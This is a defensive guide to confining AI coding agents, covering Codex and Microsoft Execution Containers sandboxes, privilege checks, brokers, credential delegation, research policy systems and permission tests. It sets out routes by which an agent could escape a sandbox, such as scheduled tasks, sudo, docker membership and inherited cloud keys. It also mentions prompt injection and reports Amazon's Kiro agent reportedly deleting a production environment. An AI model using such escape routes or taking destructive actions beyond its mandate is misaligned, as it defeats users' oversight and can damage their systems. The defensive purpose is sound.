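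Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), a page that tracks one Codex developer's changes, lists two settings for using the containers. Since 17 September, people have been able to select them with `windows.sandbox = "mxc"`. Codex then won't run a command if the containers aren't available. Five days later, OpenAI added `prefer_mxc`, which uses the containers where it can and otherwise keeps the user's previous sandbox. This setting was off by default when OpenAI introduced it. The page also labels the elevated and unelevated versions "legacy", so OpenAI probably means to replace them eventually.

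Unlike the older sandbox, the containers can't stop a command from opening a server on alice's machine or connecting to one already running there. If her settings explicitly forbid this, `prefer_mxc` leaves her on the older sandbox. Before switching, she should check whether any local service, such as a test database, accepts connections without a password.

According to IlSoftware.it, Microsoft's lightest containers on Windows build on AppContainer. OpenAI may therefore be returning to the first mechanism it rejected. It had objected that nobody could list in advance everything a coding agent would need. Codex now has a permission profile for each session and passes it to the container along with the command, so at least the folders and network access no longer have to be fixed when OpenAI builds the app.

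## Keeping administrator rights and account changes out of reach

The setup program for Codex's Windows sandbox briefly needs administrator rights to create two users and add a firewall rule. If the agent's commands had those rights, they could delete the users or switch off the rule. Limits based on accounts and file permissions don't hold if the agent can act as an administrator, which many ordinary-looking accounts allow.

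### Which right each operation needs

| Operation | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Create a user or change group membership | Normally root, who owns the files that list users and groups | Membership of Administrators |
| Change a password | The current password for one's own, root for anyone else's | The current password for one's own, Administrators for anyone else's |
| Install a service for the whole machine | Root | The right to create services, which only Administrators have by default |
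| Schedule a task | Nothing special if it runs as the same user, root if it runs as another | Nothing special if it runs as the same user, Administrators if it runs as the system |
| Change a file's permissions or ACL | Ownership of the file, or `CAP_FOWNER` | `WRITE_DAC` on the file, which its owner normally has |
| Change a file's owner | `CAP_CHOWN` | `WRITE_OWNER` on the file or `SeTakeOwnershipPrivilege` to take it, `SeRestorePrivilege` to give it to someone else |
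| Use stored credentials | Read access to the file, or a session in which the password store is unlocked | For most of what Windows saves for a user, running as that user |

The names that begin with CAP are Linux capabilities. According to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, Linux divides root's powers into these units so that a process can hold some without the others. They have little in common with Hardy's capabilities. `CAP_CHOWN`, for example, lets a process change the owner of any file on the machine, rather than referring to a particular file. The similar privileges in a Windows access token have names that begin with Se.

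A few Linux capabilities are nearly as powerful as root. A process with `CAP_SETUID` can become any user, and one with `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE` can ignore the permission bits on every file. `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` gives a process access to other processes' memory, which may contain passwords. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` covers so many operations, from mounting disks to suspending another process's seccomp filter, that the man page calls it "the new root". On Windows, `SeDebugPrivilege` gives access to other users' processes, and `SeBackupPrivilege` lets a program read files regardless of their access control lists.

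An agent can use a scheduled task to escape its sandbox even without administrator rights. The system's scheduler starts the task later, outside the agent's process tree, so a task created under alice's account runs with all her rights and none of the sandbox's limits. The sandbox therefore has to stop the agent from creating scheduled tasks. If the agent has its own account, a scheduled task gets only that account's rights.

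### How an ordinary account comes to hold administrator rights

On Linux, `sudo` runs a command as root for any user its settings allow. The first account on a personal machine often belongs to a group, usually `sudo` or `wheel`, whose members can run any command this way. Alice normally has to type her password, which the agent doesn't know. But cloud providers' standard Linux images usually let the default account skip the password, so an agent running as that account can become root by putting `sudo` in front of a command. Even where a password is required, `sudo` doesn't ask for it again for several minutes after alice types it, at least in the same terminal.

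Membership of the `docker` group is close to having root, because Docker's service normally runs as root and accepts commands from every member. The same is true of `lxd`, the group for another container manager. These memberships are easy to overlook because people usually join the groups to avoid typing `sudo` and then forget about it.

Windows gives a member of Administrators two access tokens at sign-in. Ordinary programs get the token without administrator rights, and a program gets the full token only after a prompt. An agent that alice starts from a normal terminal therefore has limited rights, but if she opened the terminal with "Run as administrator", the agent and everything it starts inherit the full token. Microsoft's rule that an agent must never exceed its user's rights does not prevent this when the user is an administrator.

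An account can also gain rights through a file. If a nightly root job runs a script from a folder the agent can write to, the agent can replace the script with its own commands, which will then run as root.

Cloud credentials create the same problem away from the machine. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, notes that coding assistants take their credentials from the developer's environment, through a named profile or environment variables. Developers often use their own administrator credentials or even a production role. The local kernel allows the connection because the host is permitted, and the cloud service accepts the request because the credential is valid. An agent without any special rights on alice's laptop could therefore use these credentials to delete her company's database.

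### Checking an account before an agent uses it

These checks should run in the same kind of session the agent will start from, because the agent inherits its groups, tokens and environment variables from the parent process.

| Check | Linux | Windows | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and groups | `id` | `whoami /groups` | User ID 0, `sudo`, `wheel`, `docker`, `lxd`, Administrators, Backup Operators |
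| Elevation | `sudo -n -l` | `whoami /groups` | `NOPASSWD` on Linux, "High Mandatory Level" on Windows |
| Special rights | `grep Cap /proc/self/status` | `whoami /priv` | A `CapEff` value other than zero, or any of the Windows privileges named above |
| Names of environment variables | `compgen -e` in Bash | `(Get-ChildItem Env:).Name` in PowerShell | Names that contain KEY, TOKEN or SECRET, and `AWS_PROFILE` |
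| Saved credentials | `ls -a ~` | `cmdkey /list` | Folders such as `.aws`, `.kube` and `.ssh`, and entries for company servers |
| Cloud identity | `aws sts get-caller-identity` | the same command | A person's own identity, an administrator role or a production role |
| Scheduled work | `crontab -l`, `systemctl list-timers` | `schtasks /query` | Jobs that run files the agent can change |

Some of the output is misleading. A `sudo` message that a password is required usually means only that no rule lets the account skip it. Alice may still be able to run everything as root once she types it. In the output of `whoami /priv`, "Disabled" means that the process holds the privilege and can turn it on, so only a privilege missing from the list is safe. On Linux, the `CapBnd` line normally shows a long value even for an ordinary account, because it is an upper limit on what later programs could gain.

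Removing alice from the `docker` group doesn't affect programs that are already running, so she has to sign out and in again before repeating the check. The two commands that list variables print only their names, so secrets don't appear on the screen or, if the agent runs the commands, in the model's input.

Cloud permissions deserve the most attention. AWS published a scale for rating how organisations manage agents' permissions. At the lowest level, keys are shared, agents and people use the same roles, and there is no way to revoke access. At the next level, each agent has its own role.

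### Removing rights from a process and its children

The simplest control is to run the agent under an account without any of these rights. An administrator can create an account called alice-agent, keep it out of every administrative group and give it no `sudo` rule. If the agent has to run as alice, the launcher can instead remove rights from the agent's processes.

On Linux, the launcher can keep `sudo` from gaining root by setting a flag called `no_new_privs`. The `sudo` program is marked set-user-ID, so the kernel normally starts it as root no matter who runs it. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* explains that the kernel ignores this marking once the flag is on. `sudo` then starts with alice's own rights and can't run commands as root, even if its settings would let her skip the password. The kernel also ignores set-group-ID markings and capabilities attached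 to a program's file. Any process can set the flag without administrator rights, every child inherits it, and no process can unset it. An ordinary user has to set it before installing a seccomp filter, so a seccomp sandbox that alice starts without administrator rights already has it.

The flag affects only rights that a process would gain by starting another program, so a process that is already root stays root. A process can also still receive an open file from another program through a socket and send requests to a service that runs as root. An agent in the `docker` group therefore keeps its access to Docker unless the sandbox also blocks Docker's socket. According to the kernel documentation, mandatory access control systems may fail to tighten their rules for a new program when the flag is on, so anyone who combines the flag with SELinux should test the result.

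A process can also drop capabilities. According to the man page, a thread that drops one from its permitted set can never get it back, except by starting a set-user-ID-root program or a program whose file carries that capability. `no_new_privs` closes both exceptions. If P is the set of capabilities a process may use, then with the flag on:

P after starting a program ⊆ P before

An ordinary user's process normally starts with no capabilities, so its set stays empty. Dropping capabilities matters more for a container or service that starts as root. A web server might keep only `CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE`, which lets it use port 80. But a process that drops every capability and keeps user ID 0 still owns root's files, including the list of accounts, and the ordinary permission bits let an owner write to them. To prevent this, the process also has to change to another user or run where those files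 are read-only.

On Windows, the launcher can create a restricted token with privileges deleted. For an administrator's token, it must also mark the Administrators group as "deny only", because access control lists grant rights to the group itself. Windows then uses the group to refuse access but never to allow it.

### Installing one package through a broker

Some tasks need administrator rights. In *Permission Denied*, GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model running in Codex, completed 71.9% of tasks as root but only 56.6% as an ordinary user with the same open network and files. People who see a drop like that are tempted to restore the agent's root access.

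Suppose alice's agent is building `ledger`, and the build stops because the machine lacks `libpq-dev`, the files that programs need to work with a PostgreSQL database. Alice should first check whether the package has to be installed for the whole machine. JavaScript and Python libraries can usually go in the project folder, which takes no special rights, but `libpq-dev` normally comes from Debian's package manager, `apt-get`, which needs root. For a single package, the best answer is for alice to install it herself. If her agents need such packages every week, an administrator can set up a broker, a small program that has the necessary rights and performs one named operation for programs that don't.

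The heart of the broker might look like this in Python:

```python
ALLOWED = {"libpq-dev", "libxml2-dev"}

def install(caller_uid, name):
    if caller_uid != AGENT_UID or name not in ALLOWED:
        return "refused"
    result = subprocess.run(
        ["/usr/bin/apt-get", "install", "--yes", "--no-remove", name],
        env={"PATH": "/usr/sbin:/usr/bin:/sbin:/bin",
             "DEBIAN_FRONTEND": "noninteractive"})
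    return "installed" if result.returncode == 0 else "failed"
```

The broker runs as root and waits for requests on a local socket. When the build fails:

1. The agent runs a small client program, which sends the text `libpq-dev` to the socket.
2. The broker gets the caller's user ID from the kernel and checks that it belongs to alice-agent.
3. It compares the whole text with its list.
4. It runs `apt-get` with fixed options and a fixed environment, using the package sources that the administrator has chosen.
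5. It records the request and returns one word.

A `sudo` rule for one script would be simpler, but it wouldn't work under `no_new_privs`. The broker is already running, so the flag doesn't get in its way. For the same reason, it could become a confused deputy like the Tymshare compiler, and the check on the arguments has to prevent that:

| Request | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `libpq-dev` | Installs it | The name is on the list |
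| `nginx` | Refuses | This package would add a web server that runs as a service |
| `libpq-dev` followed by an option | Refuses | The whole text has to match, so the agent can't change how `apt-get` behaves |
| A package file in the workspace | Refuses | The agent could have written the file |

Each package on the list still requires a lot of trust, because a Debian package can run scripts as root during installation and bring in other packages. Somebody should check what each package installs before adding it. A broker that accepted any package from Debian's collection would be convenient, but it would let the agent add services and set-user-ID programs that nobody had considered. The broker should also load its code and list only from folders the agent can't change.

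Microsoft suggests activating a role only while the work needs it, which can work well for a narrow cloud role. Root access is riskier, even for one minute, because the agent could use that time to create a user or install a service that would remain after the access ended.

### Using credentials without handing them over

A broker can protect secrets in the same way. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, describe the usual practice of giving an agent the secret itself as "authorization by exposure". For example, an agent given a token to push code to GitHub can use it for anything the token permits, any number of times. They cite an audit that found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of 17,022 add-on skills for agents, about 3%.

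Their protocol delegates one operation at a time. The agent proposes an operation, such as pushing a particular branch. Alice approves it on her own device, which signs a fingerprint of that exact operation together with a value that works only once. A custodian, the program that keeps the token, checks the signature, performs the operation and returns only the result. If a web page takes control of the agent, the agent can propose a harmful push but can't carry it out without Alice's approval.

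The proxies that swap placeholders for real secrets also hide the token, but they don't tie alice's approval to one operation, so the agent can keep sending requests to an approved host. Yu and colleagues' version is stricter but demands more of alice. The software adds less than a millisecond to each call, so nearly all the delay comes from waiting for her. That wait is reasonable for publishing a release but not for every push. The custodian also handles the secret in memory, and protecting it there requires special hardware.

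For cloud work, narrow credentials are usually more practical. A program that a company has written itself can request temporary AWS credentials for each tool and attach a session policy, which can only take permissions away. The company's security team can also set a permission boundary, the most that a role may ever allow. The result is another intersection:

effective permissions = role's policies ∩ permission boundary ∩ session policy

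People who use a ready-made agent such as Claude Code can't add a session policy to each of its calls. They have to choose a narrow role before the agent starts, and the permission boundary limits what the agent can do if that role is too broad.

AWS can also mark requests that pass through its own tool servers, so a policy can, for example, block deletions by agents but allow them by people. But an agent with a shell can call AWS directly, and such a policy would not block those deletions because the requests are unmarked. AWS says that role permissions then become the main control. If the role lacks permission to delete, the deletion is refused whether or not the request is marked.

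### Kiro and the AWS interruption of December 2025

In December 2025, AWS customers temporarily lost access to Cost Explorer, which shows their spending. The Financial Times linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, on 19 February 2026. Amazon disputed the report the next day.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which such changes normally required. The newspaper also reported a second incident involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer.

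In its published reply, Amazon blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or with manual work. It says the event briefly interrupted one service in one of 39 regions and led to no customer inquiries. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. In the published reply, Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", while The Decoder quotes it as saying that the second incident didn't affect a customer-facing AWS service. Both statements could be true if the second incident was purely internal.

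The two accounts disagree about the cause but largely agree about the permissions. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. If Kiro did, the agent decided to delete it and the broad role allowed it to. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. But AWS's own security guidance says that developers' permissions rely on human judgement as a safeguard, and that an agent that inherits them lacks that safeguard. By that reasoning, a role that is tolerable for an engineer can be too broad for the engineer's agent.

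A separate role for Kiro, without permission to delete production systems, would have prevented the deletion. Restrictions on the engineer's own computer, such as `no_new_privs`, would not have stopped a deletion that AWS's servers accepted. Amazon's response included mandatory peer review for production access, which helps whichever version of events is correct. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, went further and told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production.

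AWS plans to launch a service, IAM for Agents, that will give each agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity and credentials, separate from those of the person running it, according to *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (Kelly, 2026). *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (KBY Technologies, 2026) quotes AWS's principle that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for", and notes that AWS has not yet explained how the new identities will work with existing roles. That principle alone wouldn't have prevented the December interruption because, according to Amazon, the person running the agent already had too much access.

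## Working out the permissions a task needs

Writing a role narrow enough to have stopped Kiro requires knowing which permissions the task needs. When an agent chooses its own steps, nobody fully knows that until the task is done.

Suppose alice tells her agent to fix a failing tax test in `ledger`. The permissions it needs depend on what is wrong:

| Cause of the failure | What the agent needs besides reading the project |
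|---|---|
| A mistake in the code | Write to `src/tax.py` |
| An outdated library | Connect to the package registry, and write to `package.json` and the library folder |
| A wrong rate in a data file outside the project | Read and write `finance/rates.csv` |

A set of permissions is sufficient if the agent can finish the task with only those permissions. It is minimal if removing any one of them makes it insufficient. The three rows give three minimal sets that share only read access to the project. To choose the right one in advance, alice would have to know the cause, which is what she asked the agent to find. She could grant all three, but then the agent would always have permissions it doesn't need.

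The agent's idea of what it needs may also differ from its owner's. In an example from *Microsoft Execution Containers*, a coding agent has to update a website and may read the production server's configuration to see how the site is deployed. It could decide that changing that configuration is the quickest way to finish, and break the live site.

People can look for the permissions a task needs by recording which ones a run uses, by deriving rules from the request, or by having the agent ask for them as it works.

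| Method | When the rules appear | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Observe a run | After a trial run | Allowing whatever the trial happened to touch |
| Derive rules from the request | Before the work, with possible updates | Leaving out a step nobody foresaw |
| Ask a person | During the work | Approving without reading |

### How Microsoft Execution Containers turn a policy into limits

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), generally available since 7 October 2026, support the first method. MXC is a set of software libraries that developers build into their own programs. They can use it to confine code written by a model, a plugin, a harness or a whole agent. The developer lists the permitted resources in a JSON policy, which stays out of the agent's reach. This simplified policy for `ledger` uses the field names from Microsoft's sample code of June 2026:

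```json
{
  "filesystem": {
    "readonlyPaths": ["C:\\Users\\alice\\ledger"],
    "readwritePaths": ["C:\\Users\\alice\\ledger\\src",
                       "C:\\Users\\alice\\ledger\\build"]
  },
  "network": { "allowOutbound": false },
  "timeoutMs": 30000
}
```

A real policy also has to include the compiler, Node and a temporary folder. Microsoft's sample calls two functions to find these on the machine. Other settings control the clipboard and the display.

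Process containers are the lightest kind. *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026) uses the preview's source code to explain how they work on Windows. On recent versions of Windows, MXC passes the whole policy to the operating system in a single call. On other versions, it creates an AppContainer, which starts with almost no access and has its own security identifier (SID), and adds entries for that SID to the access control lists of the permitted files. MXC removes these entries after the run, or at its next start if a crash left any behind. OpenAI's Windows sandbox left similar entries on people's disks.

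The AppContainer method also solves two problems from earlier sections. The program gets a fresh set of environment variables, so it doesn't inherit service keys from its parent. Windows Firewall can match an AppContainer's SID, though not the SID that OpenAI invented, so a firewall rule can cover the agent's commands without a second user account.

Session containers use a second account, much like the Windows agent accounts. In the June code, MXC created a new Windows user, shared the listed folders with it, ran the work and then removed the user. Sharing a folder also shared everything below it. As a stopgap, MXC silently dropped requests to share whole drives, the Windows folder or the folder that holds all user profiles, so a policy could list a folder that was never shared with the agent.

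| | Process container | Session container |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Windows 11, macOS and Linux | Windows 11 |
| Account | The user's, with restrictions | A separate Windows account |
| Desktop and clipboard | The user's, as far as the policy allows | Its own |
| Oldest suitable build of Windows 11 24H2 | 26100.9278 | 26100.9550 |
| Reports on unlisted access | On Windows only | None |

The build numbers come from IlSoftware.it. MXC can also run Linux tools in a container based on Windows Subsystem for Linux, and it has an experimental microVM for riskier work.

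### From a refused file to a proposed rule

Clubic describes three modes for a process container. Enforcement mode refuses any access that the policy doesn't permit. Learning mode refuses the same accesses and lists them in a JSON report. Permissive mode lists them but allows them unless another protection, such as the file's own permissions, blocks them.

Suppose alice runs the tests in learning mode under the policy above, and one test compares its results with `rates.csv` in her `finance` folder:

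1. `npm test` starts Node, which tries to open `C:\Users\alice\finance\rates.csv`.
2. Windows finds nothing in the policy that covers this path and refuses, even though alice herself can read the file.
3. The test fails, and the refused access appears in the report.
4. Alice reads the report and drafts a rule that adds the file to `readonlyPaths`.
5. She checks that the test really needs the file, then saves the new policy.
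6. She runs the tests again, because the first refusal may have stopped the program before it reached a second missing file.

In step 4, alice has to judge how broad to make the rule, because the report shows only which file the program tried to open. A rule for that one file will stop working if next year's rates arrive in a file with a different name. A rule for the whole `finance` folder would last longer, but it would also let the agent read any payroll records kept there.

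This way of building a policy is older than AI agents. Microsoft's *Use audit events to create WDAC policy rules* describes it for a Windows feature that controls which programs may run. In audit mode, Windows lets programs run that the policy would have blocked, and records them in the event log. Administrators turn the entries into new rules and merge those rules with the original policy.

OpenShell, a sandbox from the chipmaker Nvidia, applies the idea to network access. According to Nvidia's *What is the best way to test sandbox policies in audit mode* (2026), OpenShell's log records the host, port and program for every refused connection, along with the reason it was refused. Users can then change the policy without restarting the sandbox, which saves time when an agent is halfway through a long task.

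### Why a recording is a poor judge of need

Learning mode is safe but slow, since a program may stop at each refusal and need another run. Permissive mode can find all the permissions a task needs in one run, but the agent's actions take effect. For example, if the agent deletes a folder, the report will list the deletion but the folder will still be gone.

MXC also has an `--audit` option, which writes a policy from what a tool accessed during a run. According to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a page of notes on the stable release, the option turns the sandbox off for that run, and Microsoft says never to use it on untrusted code. (The option may be permissive mode under another name.) An agent that reads web pages or other people's documents shouldn't count as trusted, even if its developer is reputable, because the text it reads can influence what it does.

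A recorded run can also include accesses that the task didn't need. An agent looking for the tax rates might search alice's entire profile folder and open hundreds of files to find one. A policy copied from that run would let the next agent read all of them. If the agent in Microsoft's website example had changed the server's configuration during a permissive run, the new policy would allow that change again. If a prompt injection had led the agent to open alice's SSH keys, the policy would allow that too. The report lists these accesses alongside the necessary ones, and a file's path doesn't show why a program opened the file.

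It helps to settle the denials first:

proposed rules = recorded accesses − denied accesses

If alice has already decided that no agent may read `.env` or write to `.git`, a recording can't reverse that.

A recording can also miss permissions that the task needs. If the agent needs a file in one run out of ten, the chance that n independent runs never touch it is 0.9ⁿ, which is 35% for ten runs and about 4% for thirty. Few people will do thirty trial runs for one policy, so even a carefully recorded policy will sometimes block legitimate work.

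Recording works best for the parts of a job that barely change. When alice runs `npm test` herself on code she trusts, Node, make and the test runner read much the same files each time, so she can record those accesses once and reuse the rules for many tasks. The agent's other accesses vary with the request, so a recording of one task is little help in working out which other permissions the next one needs.

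### What the stable release of MXC supports

When the preview came out in June, Microsoft warned against treating any MXC profile as a security boundary and said that some generated policies were too permissive. Several controls were also missing. The right-hand column is based on the notes on the stable release, except for the second row, which comes from Microsoft's announcement.

| Control | June preview | Stable release, October 2026 |
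|---|---|---|
| Denied paths on Windows | Not supported | Enforced by Windows itself on newer systems, and by temporary denials in the files' access control lists on others |
| Limits on hosts on Windows | Not supported | A policy can name network destinations |
| Programs that ignore the proxy on Linux | Could still connect | Can't reach anything |
| Rules for particular hosts or ports on macOS | Not available directly | Still not available directly, though a proxy can filter by host name |
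| MicroVMs | Experimental | Experimental |

Denied paths matter most for recorded policies, because they let a developer allow access to a project folder while blocking the `.env` file inside it. The second row is less certain because Microsoft's announcement mentions network destinations only in general terms. Developers should therefore test host rules under Windows with one permitted host and one forbidden host before relying on them.

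Microsoft removed the warning about security boundaries on 6 October, the day before the release. According to the notes, no backend (the part that does the isolating on each system) changed along with it. The notes recommend treating MXC as protection against accidents, not against a determined attacker. They also include reactions from the forum Hacker News, where one commenter had almost no confidence in the code and another claimed to have escaped the sandbox but offered no evidence. None of this, including the removal of the warning, shows how strong or weak MXC is. A process container looks adequate for an agent that might edit the wrong file, but a virtual machine is safer for code that may be hostile.

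Companies will soon be able to use Intune, Microsoft's device management service, to add limits that apply regardless of what the developer's policy permits. A security team could then block a folder on all its machines, and a careless recording by one developer wouldn't restore access to it.

### Deriving rules from the request

A recording can't help with a task that nobody has run before. Several research systems instead decide which tool calls a task should allow.

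In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a policy is a set of rules in JSON. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on its arguments. For the tax test, one rule might let the file-writing tool write only under `ledger/src`, and another might let the command tool run only `npm test`. If a call breaks the rules, Progent blocks it and can return a message to the model, ask the user or end the run. A person can write the rules, or a language model can draft them from the request and update them during the task.

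Shi and colleagues tested Progent on three benchmarks, including AgentDojo, which gives agents simulated office, banking and travel tasks and hides hostile instructions in tool results. They report that attack success fell to 0% with little loss of task success. An earlier version of their paper reported a fall from 41.2% to 2.2% on AgentDojo. These results show that a good policy works when the tools and tasks are known, but they provide less evidence about whether alice could write one for a job she hasn't seen before.

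A model can write the rules before or after the agent investigates, and each choice has a drawback. If it reads only alice's request, text on a web page can't influence the policy, but nothing in the request shows that the real fault is an outdated library. If it updates the rules after the agent has investigated, it can add the package registry, but by then it is also reading material that an attacker may have written, and a prompt injection could cause it to widen the policy. Updates that only remove permissions avoid this danger, but those that add permissions need a check outside the model, such as a fixed upper limit or alice's approval.

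*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents that use online accounts such as email and calendars. These services already divide access into named permissions called scopes. MiniScope works out how the scopes relate to each other and to the available tool calls, then looks for the least access that covers the calls a task needs:

choose the least powerful set S such that every planned call is covered by some scope in S

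For example, an agent that has to read alice's calendar and add a meeting needs a scope for viewing and editing events. It doesn't need Google's broader calendar scope, which would also let it share or permanently delete whole calendars. MiniScope then prompts the user for permission, much as a phone does when an app tries to use the camera.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic tasks they built from ten popular applications. It added 1–6% to the agent's response time and kept permissions narrower than a system in which a language model chose them. The comparison measures excess permissions, not resistance to attack. If alice's task requires sending email, the scope for sending email also lets the agent send a message requested by a prompt injection.

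Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) address that gap in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. Their framework, SEAgent, applies mandatory access control to tool calls. Agents, tools and data carry attributes, such as how sensitive or trustworthy they are, and SEAgent keeps a graph of how information has moved between them, so a rule can block a call because of where its input came from. In principle, this could stop alice's agent from changing payroll.csv after reading bob's line in a shared document, even though alice has permission to write to the file. Ji and colleagues report that SEAgent blocked various kinds of attack, including confused deputies among several agents, with few false alarms and negligible delay. Its weak point is that somebody has to assign the attributes, such as labelling the shared document untrustworthy, before a rule can use them.

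All three systems check a tool call before the harness carries it out, but they don't check the processes that a permitted command starts. Other permission rules in the harness have the same limitation. The systems are most useful where each tool does one well-defined thing, such as sending an email. An agent with a tool that can run arbitrary commands also needs limits enforced by the kernel.

### Asking a person during the work

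An approval prompt lets alice decide on a permission when the agent needs it, so she doesn't have to foresee the need. When the agent finds that the tax rates are wrong, it can ask to edit `rates.csv`. Her answer should specify both what the agent may do and how long the permission lasts.

| Grant | When it ends | Where it suits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time | After one action | Publishing a release or deleting data | Frequent actions cause frequent prompts |
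| Session | When the session closes | A folder needed for today's work | The agent can use it for later requests in the same session |
| Expiring | At a set time | A cloud role for a planned change | It may run out halfway through the task |
| Lasting | When somebody removes it | A package cache used by every build | People forget that it exists |

In GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, `/add-dir` followed by a path lets the agent read and write that directory for the current session only, while `/sandbox config` saves a lasting change. GitHub says that if the sandbox blocks a command, alice may get a prompt that lets her keep the block, run that command once outside the sandbox, or turn the sandbox off for the rest of the session.

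Running the command once gives it all of alice's rights, as with Claude Code's retries. If `npm test` failed only because it couldn't read `rates.csv`, alice could use `/add-dir` on the `finance` folder instead. That access lasts longer but covers only one folder, so it is the better choice if the folder holds nothing else of value. If the folder also holds payroll records, alice could copy the rates file into the project.

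Copilot has two features that make such decisions easier. It offers to retry a command outside the sandbox only if the sandbox probably caused the failure and the retry could help, so alice doesn't have to consider requests that would achieve nothing. She can also type `/sandbox policy npm install` to see which paths and network access that command would get, without running it.

Expiring grants are rarer in coding tools, where closing the session is often the nearest substitute. For single commands, MXC provides something close to an expiring grant. The policy for `ledger` applies to one run, and its last line stops that run after 30 seconds, so later commands can't use the permissions it grants.

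### Habitual approval and the 84% figure

People stop reading prompts when nearly all of them are harmless. Docker's *The 3Cs* calls this "consent fatigue" and argues that nobody can meaningfully review hundreds of actions that agents carry out in parallel. This is the opinion of a company that sells containers, but simple arithmetic supports it. Zhao's estimate for a typical coding task implies that someone who runs ten such tasks a day and has to approve every change would see about 150 prompts. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, alice would see one about every seven working days, among 999 harmless ones, and would have little reason to expect it.

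Users who are tired of permission prompts are likely to choose lasting grants, which reduce the number of prompts. Lasting grants also tend to be the broadest, so these users may give the agent far more access than the task needs.

Anthropic found that using a sandbox internally cut prompts by 84%. At that rate, a task that would have caused 15 prompts would cause two or three, few enough for alice to reasonably read. Other people's reductions may differ.

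The figure is good evidence that fixed limits can replace many routine approvals, provided that somebody has chosen those limits with care. But it counts only interruptions. It doesn't show how many harmful actions the sandbox stopped, whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully, or whether the sandbox's rules were close to the minimum. A sandbox that allowed everything could cut prompts by 100%. Because Claude Code's sandbox allows broad read access by default, some of the prompts it removes may have concerned files that the task didn't need.

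The remaining prompts should cover actions that are hard to undo or that a kernel rule can't tell apart from acceptable ones, such as pushing unfinished work to a permitted server. For files and folders, alice often doesn't need to decide while the agent waits. One Hacker News commenter wanted a sandbox that starts with minimal access and lets people grant refused requests later from a dashboard, while the agent carries on with other work. MXC's learning mode already produces the list such a dashboard would need. Alice could review it once at the end of the day, with the task's result in front of her, and add only the permissions she can explain.

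## Testing the limits and measuring what they cost

A saved policy shows what alice meant to allow, but not whether her computer enforces it. To find out, she needs to have the agent try both actions the policy allows and actions it forbids.

### Forty-two tests for one policy

Each test operation that should fail needs a similar one that should succeed. If the agent can't delete a file in `shared/`, the permission rule may be blocking it, or the file may not exist. If the agent can delete a file in `build/` the same way, the rule is the more likely explanation for the failure in `shared/`.

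Alice should run the tests on a copy of `ledger` with the same permissions and dummy values in `.env`, so that a missing limit does no harm. She also has to change any absolute paths in the rules to point to the copy.

| Right | Should succeed | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Read `src/main.py` | Read `.env` |
| Write | Add a line to `src/probe.txt` | Add a line to `shared/probe.txt` |
| Execute | Run `build/hello` | Run `private/hello`, in a folder closed to the agent |
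| Create | Create `build/new.txt` | Create `shared/new.txt` |
| Delete | Delete `build/old.txt` | Delete `shared/old.txt` |
| Start a process | Start `true` | Start `true` as root, with `sudo -n true` |
| Change an account | Look up the agent's own account, with `id` | Add that account to an empty group called `limit-test` |

`true` is a program that does nothing, so starting it as root is harmless. The two tests in the last row try different kinds of action because the agent shouldn't be able to change any account. The permitted test only shows that the agent can look up account information.

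Alice should try each operation through a built-in tool, through a shell command, and through a child process, such as a script that the agent starts. Different checks may cover these three routes, so a result from one route is weak evidence about the others.

7 rights × 2 expected results × 3 routes = 42 tests

Some harnesses have no built-in tool for deleting files or changing accounts. Alice should record tests of those actions as "no such tool", not as refusals. If the model declines to try an action, she hasn't tested the limit. After each test, she should check the file from her own terminal instead of relying on the agent's description.

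Three sample results show how to read the table:

| Test | Built-in tool | Shell command | Child process | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read `.env` (should fail) | succeeds | fails | fails | The sandbox has a rule for this file, but the harness doesn't |
| Delete `shared/old.txt` (should fail) | no such tool | fails | succeeds | A rule checks the command's text, with no kernel limit behind it |
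| Create `build/new.txt` (should succeed) | fails | fails | fails | The limits are too tight, or `build/` is missing |

In Claude Code, alice would fix the `.env` result by adding a permission rule that denies `Read(./.env)`, and the deletion by adding `shared` to `denyWrite`. Until she fixes the last fault, the agent can't create files anywhere, so a refusal to create one in `shared/` doesn't show that the directory is protected.

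Boundary-Bench, the test software released with *Permission Denied*, makes similar checks before each run. It tries the forbidden operations, checks that child processes inherit the limits, and confirms that permitted operations still work. If a required check fails, it discards the environment and starts a new one. Alice doesn't need to repeat her tests before every run, but an update to the agent, the operating system or the settings is a good reason to repeat them.

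### The write probe in Claude Code's documentation

The simplest real check takes a few seconds. With the sandbox on, alice asks Claude to run this command, which tries to create an empty file in her home directory:

```
touch ~/sandbox-probe
```

The command should fail unless alice has made her home directory writable, for example by starting Claude Code there. If it succeeds, Anthropic advises deleting the file and running `/sandbox` to check that the sandbox is on and has the packages it needs. Claude Code looks for those packages only at startup, so she has to restart it after installing one.

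She has to ask Claude to run the command. Commands she types herself after a `!` in Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox, so the file would appear even if the sandbox worked.

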